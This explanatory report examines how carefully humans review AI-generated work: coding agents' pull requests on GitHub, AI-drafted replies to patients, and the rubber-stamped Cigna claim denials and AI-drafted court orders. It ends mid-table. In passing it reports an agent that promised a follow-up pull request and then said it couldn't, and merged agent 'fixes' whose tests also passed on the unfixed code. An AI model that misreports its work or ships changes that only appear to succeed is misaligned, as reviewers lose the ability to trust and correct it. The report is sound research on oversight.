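On GitHub, the main host for public code, programmers and AI agents can open pull requests. Each one shows the new lines next to the old ones, and the project's automated tests usually run on it. Reviewers, who may be people or AI systems, can comment on particular lines. A reviewer can approve the change, request changes, or comment without doing either (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*). Someone with the right permissions then merges the request into the project or closes it. Some projects require another person's approval first, while others let people merge their own requests.

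### How often anyone reviewed the code

Much of the research uses a dataset described in *AIDev* (2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests opened up to 1 August 2025 by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 of these requests, from repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They found no recorded review for 61% of them.

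That sounds alarming, but human-written requests often go without review too. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds within repositories that contained both. The table converts their counts into shares of all requests:

| | AI-written, all repositories | AI-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
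| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only human reviewers | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, 29% of AI-written requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of human-written ones.

Humans reviewed nearly the same share of AI-written and human-written requests: at least one human reviewed 2,896 of the 9,616 AI-written requests (30.1%) and 1,718 of the 5,574 human-written ones (30.8%). Among the requests that got a review, humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. This gap arose mainly because AI reviewers more often took part alongside people on AI-written requests, rather than because people neglected AI code.

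The 61% comes mostly from the other repositories, where 74% of AI-written requests had no recorded review. The comparison of shared repositories leaves out smaller projects, because AIDev's human-written sample covers only repositories with 500 stars or more. The mix of agents probably differs between the two groups too. Codex opened 65% of the requests in the full sample, but only 38% in an earlier sample limited to repositories with 500 stars or more (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*). Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found review records for 5.4% of Codex's requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

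In their smaller sample, Li and colleagues also found that human-written requests went without explicit review more often than AI-written ones (75% versus 58%). Both percentages are much higher than in the shared repositories, probably because they counted fewer things as review.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) also misquote the 61%, giving it as the share of AI-written requests without human review, but that share is 84%.

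### What people wrote

AI-written and human-written requests differed more in their human comments than in how many had a human reviewer. In the shared repositories, 26% of the human comments on AI-written requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written requests. Another 9% of the comments on AI-written requests and 5% on human-written ones dealt with automated tests and similar tools. Duma and colleagues classed the rest as human review. That leaves an average of 1.4 review comments for each AI-written request that had a human reviewer, and 2.4 for each human-written one.

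This 40% gap is the best sign in the study that people scrutinised AI code less, but part of it comes from how the researchers sorted the comments. They classed a comment as a command if it contained an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "update". "@copilot fix the refund calculation" would therefore count as a command, while "please fix the refund calculation" would count as review, although both reviewers found the same error. If all the commands counted as review, the gap would shrink to 18%.

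The review category also includes remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), "thanks" and "done", because the people who labelled the comments often disagreed about what counted as review. A comment's length is no better guide to its value, since a three-word comment such as "This ignores refunds" could prevent a serious billing error. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that human comments on particular lines of AI-written pull requests had a median length of 11 words, and 24% had five words or fewer.

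### What the record leaves out

Duma and colleagues count a request as reviewed only if a reviewer wrote something, because they had no way to tell a silent approval from an unread request. Their count therefore leaves out reviewers who read every line and approve without commenting, and includes those who write "lgtm" without opening the file.

Requests that nobody reviewed may never have been merged. By Kraishan's counts, projects merged 24,014 (71%) of the same 33,596 requests. Even if every reviewed request was merged, at least 11,039 of the merged requests (46%) had no recorded review, and at least 18,664 (78%) had no recorded human reviewer. The counts don't measure how many of the merged requests someone had read.

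The person who asked the agent for the code may have checked it before the pull request was opened. A Codex user can inspect the finished changes before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens the request first and then does its work there. Copilot's pull requests therefore include instructions that a Codex user would have given elsewhere. This difference may also help explain why, in the data from Li and colleagues, accepted requests took a median of 18 minutes to merge for Codex and 17 hours for Copilot, compared with about four hours for human-written ones. The 18 minutes may not include the time someone spent reading the code.

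Counting the developer who invoked the agent as an independent reviewer can reverse the result. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed a different collection of public pull requests. That developer was the only person who examined 40.1% of the AI-written requests, while the author was the only person who examined 21.5% of the human-written ones. If the developer counts as an independent reviewer, AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code, and if not, it gets less. Either choice is defensible, because the developer didn't write the code and can look at it afresh, but also chose the task and wants it finished.

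Some repositories are hobby projects whose only maintainer has nobody else to ask for a review. A repository with 100 stars may have no users who depend on it, so merging a change unread may do little harm.

A few prolific users can also distort the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at repositories for AI research and development, and counted only formal reviews by a human other than the author. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests involving AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%.

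### Longer conversations about AI code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and reported that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds when they review AI-written code. This seems to contradict the finding that people wrote fewer review comments on AI-written code.

The studies measure different things. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) began with a human reviewing AI-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about one extra comment per five conversations. The comment count also includes the AI's replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and later said it couldn't. Exchanges like this make a conversation longer without making the review more thorough. Because a conversation exists only if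 someone commented, the study can't measure how many AI-written requests got no comments.

When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. For AI-written code, the share was 17%. Reviewers may ask less often because they doubt that an agent can explain its choices, but they may then fail to notice that it misunderstood what the code was supposed to do.

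### Why acceptance rates disagree

Published acceptance rates for the same agent can differ by more than 30 percentage points. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's requests. In the AIDev samples, the rate is much lower:

| Sample | Codex | Copilot | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: 500+ stars, to June 2025 | 65.3% | 38.2% | 52.5% | 76.8% |
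| Kraishan: over 100 stars, to July 2025 | 82.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 76.4% |
| Watanabe and colleagues: 10+ stars, closed requests only, to April 2025 | – | – | 83.8% | 91.0% |

Watanabe and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open. Doing the same with the figures from Li and colleagues raises Claude Code's acceptance rate from 52.5% to about 62%, so most of the gap between the two studies must have another cause. One possible cause is that Watanabe and colleagues kept an AI-written request only if they could match it with a human-written one by the same person in the same project. Everyone in their sample had therefore also contributed their own code, and maintainers may have trusted them more. Projects accepted 91% of the requests these people wrote themselves.

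A lack of corrections is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Among the same 567 AI-written requests, projects merged 54.9% of the accepted ones without revision, compared with 58.5% of the accepted human-written requests.

Whether AI-written or human-written code has the higher acceptance rate can depend on the choice of repositories. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Undisclosed AI-written pull requests had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than human-written ones overall, but 4.0 points lower within the same repository. Agents evidently did more of their work in projects that merge nearly everything.

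The comparison within repositories is better evidence of how reviewers treat AI code, and it suggests that they are stricter with it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five repositories in the first half of 2025. These projects merged about 95% of both human-written and AI-written requests when someone other than the author had approved them. Without such approval, they merged 61% of the human-written requests and 12% of the AI-written ones.

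### Whether reviewers relaxed over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written requests. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% among their earliest reviews to 42.4% among their latest. The average number of comments per review on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, meaning that reviewers inspected the code less as they got used to it.

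The share of reviews ending in approval would also rise, and comments would also fall, if the code improved and reviewers stayed equally careful. A pull request can go through several reviews before someone approves it. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval. If better code needs only one round of comments, the share rises to one in two.

Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But comments measure the faults reviewers raise, not how closely they read. Approval of human-written requests fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may still have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly.

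Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found the opposite trend. The share of merged AI-written requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, matching the steady rate for human-written requests. Both trends could be real, since more requests may get a reviewer while experienced reviewers say less about each one. The studies also cover different periods, as Yu's data ends in July 2025. The 61% figure comes from the same early period, so it is probably out of date.

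Even for human-written code, the share of pull requests without human review depends on what a study counts. Agarwal and Miller's team found 14%, but 69% of the human-written requests in Duma's shared repositories had no recorded human reviewer. Agarwal and Miller's team counted only merged requests and may have counted more kinds of activity as review.

### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, using matching questions about human-written and AI-written requests. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI code, 55% would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared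 with 29% for human-written code, and respondents relied less on test coverage.

The survey's respondents did not reject AI code outright. In a second paper on the survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they say they put effort into a pull request if it has a limited scope, a clear rationale, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code.

These answers fit the lower acceptance rates within repositories, but they make it harder to explain why projects merged thousands of AI-written requests with no recorded human review. Perhaps sceptical reviewers never saw those requests because the people who had asked for the code merged it themselves. Respondents may also have described how they would like to work rather than how they actually do. Asking the same person about both kinds of code encourages them to contrast the two, and the Greek teachers who disliked AI grading still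 deferred to an AI's harsh marks.

### Defects that reached the project

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later pull requests that fixed the same files as a merged one within 30 days, then used human judges and an AI model to decide whether each fix corrected the merged change. Of the merged requests, 3.7% of AI-written ones and 2.3% of human-written ones received such a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for AI-written requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

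The AI code may have had more defects to begin with, so this doesn't show that reviewers missed a larger share of them. If 16% of AI-written requests and 10% of human-written ones start out with a defect, reviewers who miss half the defects in each group will let through 8% and 5%, a ratio of 1.6. The counts also exclude defects that nobody noticed or fixed within 30 days.

More review activity was not reliably associated with fewer later fixes. Across all repositories, AI-written pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received fewer review comments and other review items. Within a repository, though, having ten times as many review items was associated with 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, while review time had no significant association. Difficult changes probably attract more comments and contain more bugs.

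Kraishan reaches a more favourable conclusion for some agents by counting reverts, in which a project undoes a change. Within 90 days, he found reverts for 6.1% of Codex's merged requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of human-written ones. However, many of Codex's requests came from repositories with no human-written requests in the sample, so its low rate could be due to projects that rarely revert anything. He also identified reverts by searching for revert messages in later changes to the file that a request had altered most, so he could have counted the reversal of somebody else's change to that file. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they matched repositories and checked what each fix repaired.

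Neither method would detect a change that does no visible harm but doesn't achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged requests in which agents had tried to make software faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower. Of the 28 fixes whose tests the researchers could run against the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so a reviewer could not have learned from those passing tests whether the fix worked.

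## Whether review time grows with the length of the draft

Review times might show how long reviewers spent reading a draft, which comments and approvals don't. Reviewers who read everything should take longer roughly in proportion to the draft's length. If review time stays flat as drafts get longer, each line gets less attention.

Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes reviewing 200 changed lines of code and 15 minutes reviewing 1,000. That is 3 seconds per line for the small change and 0.9 for the large one.

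The average review time per line can mislead, because every review includes some fixed time for tasks such as remembering what the code is for. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper by the makers of an AI review tool, points out that this fixed time affects small changes more. If it is five minutes and reading takes 1.5 seconds per line, a 200-line change takes 10 minutes to review and a 1,000-line change takes 30. The average falls from 3 seconds per line to 1.8, although the reviewer reads both changes at the same pace.

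A better measure is the time that each extra line adds:

extra time per line = (longer time − shorter time) ÷ (longer length − shorter length)

In the original example, 800 extra lines added five minutes to the review, a rate of 9,600 lines an hour. That is too fast for reading, so the programmer must have skimmed or skipped much of the larger change. Whether this was rubber-stamping depends on what they skipped and whether they checked it in some other way.

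Adults typically read ordinary prose silently at about 240 words a minute, or a quarter of a second per word.

### Clinic logs

Hospital software records when a physician opens a patient's message, starts a reply and sends it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study 122 primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health. Fifty-two had volunteered to try AI drafts, and the researchers randomly assigned them to get the drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 never got them. The analysis covered 10,679 replies.

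| | Change with access to drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | 5.2% to 41.0% |
| Reply time | −5.9% | −16.6% to 6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | 10.1% to 26.2% |

Reading time ends when the physician starts a reply, so it includes any time spent on the draft before then. In the group that got drafts immediately, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. The extra five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, while two drafts that the paper prints in full have 103 and 160 words.

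This doesn't mean that the physicians approved drafts after reading only a fifth of each one. A physician could click "Start with Draft" and then read the draft, and that reading counted as reply time. The figures also cover all replies by physicians with access to drafts, including those who ignored the draft and wrote their own. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford pilot in which clinicians used only 20% of the drafts on average, and reading and writing times didn't change. If the San Diego physicians read a 100-word draft in full for one message in five and ignored the rest, their average reading time would also rise by five seconds.

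A Dutch study comes closer to the test because it compares drafts of different lengths. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a university hospital. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 529 cases and kept a substantial part of it in 227. The table gives median times for those 227, with the time per word calculated from the medians:

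| | Short drafts | Medium drafts | Long drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 53 | 117 | 57 |
| Words in the draft | 34 | 53 | 100 |
| Opening the message to starting the reply | 56 s | 53 s | 55 s |
| Starting the reply to sending it | 43 s | 74 s | 145 s |
| Total time | 117 s | 144 s | 198 s |
| Total time per word of the draft | 3.4 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |

Clinicians spent much longer on long drafts than on short ones after opening them. The time before they started a reply did not increase with draft length, so measuring that alone would miss the difference. In total, a long draft took 81 seconds more than a short one for 66 extra words, or 1.2 seconds per extra word. That is about five times as long as silent reading takes, so clinicians had time to read the long drafts in full, even though the average time per word fell by about 40%.

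The logs can't confirm that the clinicians read the drafts. Some of the extra time was spent typing, and long drafts may have answered more complicated questions. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded replies that took more than six minutes to edit, which could have removed some of the most careful reviews. Neither they nor Tai-Seale's team checked how many errors the clinicians missed.

The clinicians who used a substantial part of a draft took about as long in total as those who started with a blank reply (153 seconds versus 157). This fits the wider evidence. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

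### The Dartmouth estimate of editing work

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth used 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians to estimate how much work it would take to turn an AI's draft into the reply a clinician had written (*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, presented in July 2026). They didn't time any physicians, and the hospital system wasn't using AI drafts for live messages.

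Their method uses a language model to compare the draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It counts the content that matches, the content the clinician would have to add and the content they would have to delete. The score is

score = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences and the AI's draft has ten, two of which match. The clinician would have to add two sentences and delete eight, so the score is 4 ÷ 14, or 29%. The researchers interpret this as the share of editing work that the draft saves.

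The best models scored 25% to 26%, but when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 24%. A low score may reflect differences in how clinicians write more than faults in the draft, so a physician can responsibly approve a sound reply that they would have worded differently. The score also counts additions and deletions equally, although deleting a sentence usually takes less time than writing one.

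The test was much smaller than the figure of 146,000 suggests. The researchers set aside 144,000 exchanges for training models and built their three test sets, of 100 to 300 messages each, from the remaining 2,000. The best commercial model scored 26% on the set of 100, in which the patients' messages were partly synthetic.

Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write them from scratch. The study it describes can't establish whether they do, and the announcement lists measuring physicians' editing time as future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

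The study reveals a weakness in judging review by time per word, because a reviewer could read every word of a draft slowly and still not notice a missing question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2% of their drafts. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

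### Older data on inspecting code

The best-known figures on code review speed come from a 2006 study at Cisco, long before AI agents. Fifty developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews, using a tool made by Smart Bear. Smart Bear analysed the data and summarised the results on CM Crossroads.

Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes of more than 200 lines. Smart Bear recommends reviewing no more than 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour (7.2 seconds per line at 500). It suggests that someone who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour (3.6 seconds per line) probably isn't looking at the code at all. The programmer who spent 10 minutes on 200 lines was reviewing 1,200 lines an hour, which is too fast by this standard.

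These limits deserve caution. Jason Cohen, who described the study to Dr. Dobb's, founded the company that sold the tool. According to a summary of the full study on the blog mikeconley.ca, the tool's defect records were too unreliable to use, so the defect counts came from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers also varied widely in how long they spent on the same code, which makes it hard to call any one pace normal.

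The number of defects found per thousand lines does not show what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many there were. If reviewers find three defects in 200 lines and three in 1,000, the number falls from 15 per thousand lines to 3. They may have stopped reading carefully, or the larger change may have been mostly simple code with few defects.

Later studies disagree about whether large changes take longer to review. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites one study of GitHub that found shorter pull requests got faster reviews. Another, of 97,463 pull requests, could not establish that more lines meant a longer wait. In the Linux kernel, the size of a change was linked to its review time but not to its integration time.

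### Waiting time and reading time

The time between opening and merging a pull request is a poor measure of how long reviewers spend reading it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), which describes a system at Meta, distinguishes the time a change spends in review, including waiting, from the time reviewers spend looking at it. If a change waits 13 hours and a reviewer then reads it for six minutes, doubling the reading time adds less than 1% to the total.

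Nobody appears to have published how long reviewers spend actively reading AI-written changes of widely different sizes. Most recent figures for review time include time spent waiting. Yu and colleagues found that, among repeat reviewers of AI-written pull requests, the median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, while the size of the pull requests stayed flat. The researchers suggest that the pull requests waited longer and reviewers spent less time inspecting them, but they didn't measure inspection time.

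*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that pull requests of average size merged faster when GitHub's Copilot reviewed them, but that this advantage shrank as the number of added lines grew. The authors interpret this as a sign that larger changes still require substantial human attention, but the same result could occur if large changes sat unread for longer.

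The DeputyDev paper reports that the tool cut average review time by up to 29% and time per line by up to 42%. These times are in hours, which suggests that they include waiting, and the tool's makers have an interest in a favourable result. Even if the figures are right, reviewers could have been faster because they were less careful.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. This implies that each developer produced about three times as much code. Someone who used to spend five hours a week on reviews would need more than 15 to keep reading every line at the same pace. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, but that could have happened whether reviewers were reading carefully or skimming.

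Comments per line are a rough measure of how much attention reviewers give to code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, by June 2026, human reviewers in open-source AI projects were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests than on all pull requests in early 2024. On other pull requests, they wrote 54% fewer. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line would have fallen by 65%. The 64% drop is therefore about what we would expect if reviewers were spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code. But the figures cover different groups of pull requests, so the match may be a coincidence.

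Reviewers can also leave fewer comments without checking less. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on each. Writing feedback ranked significantly lower for AI-written code than for human-written code. A reviewer may test an agent's work thoroughly but see little point in explaining the results to the agent.

Khojah and colleagues used eye tracking to measure how long practitioners looked at code, but only for short, human-written passages. Without an AI label, practitioners looked at a six-line passage for about 15 seconds and a 25-line passage for about 25 seconds. With the label, they looked for about 20 and 40 seconds, respectively.

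| | 6 lines | 25 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per line, no label | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Time per line, AI label | 3.3 s | 1.6 s |

Time per line fell by at least half for the longer passage, even though these reviewers had no backlog. But their eyes moved in jumps of similar length through most of the code, so there is no clear sign that they skimmed the longer passage. The six-line passage contained nested conditions, which take time to work out, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that time depended more on complexity than on size. A drop in time per line is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless the lines are about equally difficult.

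### Other explanations for a flat review time

Skimming can be sensible when much of a change is boilerplate, meaning standard code that repeats in nearly the same form. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 lines in the opening example are boilerplate, and the programmer skims them at 0.2 seconds each. That takes less than three minutes and leaves more than 12 for the other 200 lines, or 3.7 seconds each. At that pace, the programmer reads the important lines more slowly than the lines in the small change.

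This is riskier when an AI wrote the boilerplate, because one of 40 similar blocks may contain a mistake that the others don't. Meta's automated review system, which Adams and colleagues describe, therefore checks each change separately when a language model writes the edits. If a program makes the same fixed edit everywhere, Meta can approve the edit once and skip the AI review of each change.

Tests can also replace some reading. In Rahman and colleagues' second paper on their survey, 62.5% of respondents who described how they had adapted to AI-written code mentioned more active checks, such as examining tests, running the code or trying edge cases. A test may take no longer to run on 1,000 lines than on 200, so a reviewer who relies on tests could spend the same time on both and still check carefully. But tests only help with the behaviour they cover, as the silent defects in the coding-agent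 experiment showed.

Skilled reviewers may also go straight to the riskiest part. Meta uses a statistical model to predict which changes will cause an incident. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A reviewer with similar judgment would waste time by giving every line equal attention, although 40% of the harmful changes would fall outside the flagged 10%.

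Meta's results don't show how safe it is to skip human review in general. Incidents were one fiftieth as common among changes that went through the automated system, but the system selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. The reported speed gains are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the reduction in median closing time as "over 330%", and a time can't fall by more than 100%.

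Agarwal, Miller and colleagues combine these possibilities in a theory based on about 3,100 online documents, mostly by practitioners. Reviewers can get through more code because they have become more skilled, they read less closely, or automated review does part of the work. The theory's proposals still need to be tested, but they explain why two people can disagree about whether the same fast approvals show that review has improved.

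Some reviewers refuse long drafts. One respondent in the survey by Rahman and colleagues no longer reviews broad AI-generated rewrites in one pass. If careful reviewers split or reject such changes, the large changes that projects merge will have had less careful reviewers on average, even if no reviewer reads long changes less closely than short ones.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take a 200-line change and randomly give reviewers either the original or a version with 800 lines of correct boilerplate added. They would then plant an error in some copies, either in the original lines or in the boilerplate, and record how long reviewers looked at each part and which tests they ran. The explanations predict different results for the longer version:

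| What the reviewer does | Time on the original 200 lines | Errors missed in those lines | Errors missed in the boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | Unchanged | Unchanged | Few |
| Skims the boilerplate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Many |
| Relies on tests | Short in both versions | Those the tests don't cover | Those the tests don't cover |
| Gives up on long changes | Falls | More | Many |

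A reviewer who goes straight to the risky code would get results similar to one who skims boilerplate, so the researchers would also need to plant errors in both the risky and ordinary parts of the original 200 lines. They could show half the reviewers the same changes under a human author's name to test whether long AI-written drafts get less attention than equally long human ones.

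## Insurance denials and court orders signed with little review

Review times are usually hard to interpret, but some are too short for the reviewer to have read anything. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI and that had not gone through the usual checks. Unlike participants in most of the experiments, these doctors and judges were making real decisions that they were legally responsible for.

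### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Normally, a nurse screens a doubtful claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. More than a decade ago, a team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, built a cheaper process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis":

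1. A physician treats a patient and sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the two codes with a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to Muney and other former employees.

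The savings depended on reviewers signing denials quickly. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, so a conventional review, at a few hundred dollars, would have cost more than it saved.

Cigna denied coverage for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

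### Where the 1.2 seconds come from

ProPublica attributes the average to internal Cigna documents but doesn't publish the calculation. The average is presumably the total time divided by the number of denials, which would mean that 300,000 denials took about 100 hours.

A doctor who signs a batch of claims makes one decision about all of them, so the time per claim mostly reflects the size of the batch. One former Cigna doctor described clicking "submit" on 50 claims in ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. The average of 1.2 seconds therefore doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long.

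The article's text also gives a different speed, 1.2 seconds per claim, from the counter in its online version, which showed how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader was on the page. In a copy held by the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the counter had reached 6,618 after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds, which is 1.2 claims per second, or 0.83 seconds per claim. At 1.2 seconds per claim, it would have reached only about 4,600. Either the counter or the text presumably inverts the figure, but a doctor could not read a file at either speed.

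The number of denials is stronger evidence than the average. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 claims under Cheryl Dopke, the medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter, for the first two months of 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This calculation still relies on former Cigna doctors, who told ProPublica that the spreadsheet's figures were total denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

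### What the law required and how Cigna replied

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In California, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. Regulators told ProPublica they expect medical directors to examine patient records and use their own expertise. Maryland's insurance regulator said directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law.

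Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody is denied care because patients have already had the treatment. It adds that physicians can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and that most patients face no extra cost. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, which contradicts Muney and the former doctors.

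Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. If that was also true in early 2022, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims in two months, so both figures could be correct. But the dispute is about whether doctors reviewed the other 6%.

Cigna says PxDx involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. PxDx sorted claims by matching codes under a fixed rule, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that it is not modern AI. Because PxDx did not write text, it can't show how carefully doctors check a fluent draft.

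PxDx also makes different errors from a language model. A language model can make a new mistake in every draft, so somebody has to read each one. PxDx treats all claims with the same codes alike, so a doctor could check the list once instead of each match. But the list can't cover anything about the patient that the codes leave out. In van Terheyden's case, the software may have applied its rule correctly, and a doctor who rechecked the codes would have found nothing wrong. A doctor had to open the file to find the problem, and even then the second Cigna doctor upheld the denial.

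Two former Cigna doctors considered the system unfair to patients and complained that the claims lacked basic information, so misplaced trust in a machine is also a poor explanation for what the doctors did. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which made them accountable for speed.

### The lawsuit in 2026

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case and argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), finding that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical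 director pushes the button".

Drozd did not find that this had happened. He took the 1.2-second figure from the plaintiffs' complaint, and at that stage of a case a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' direct claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of them could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties in running their plans.

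The claims of the other three, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, never went through PxDx. Cigna sends a particular type of letter with a PxDx denial and had sent none for these claims. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, but again denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

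By August 24, 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and the lawyers were still gathering evidence, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to file their argument for suing on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna's witnesses were testifying once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*.

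### Two judges and two unfinished drafts

Judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the court orders. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges in October 2025 whether AI had been involved. They replied through the federal courts' administrative office.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
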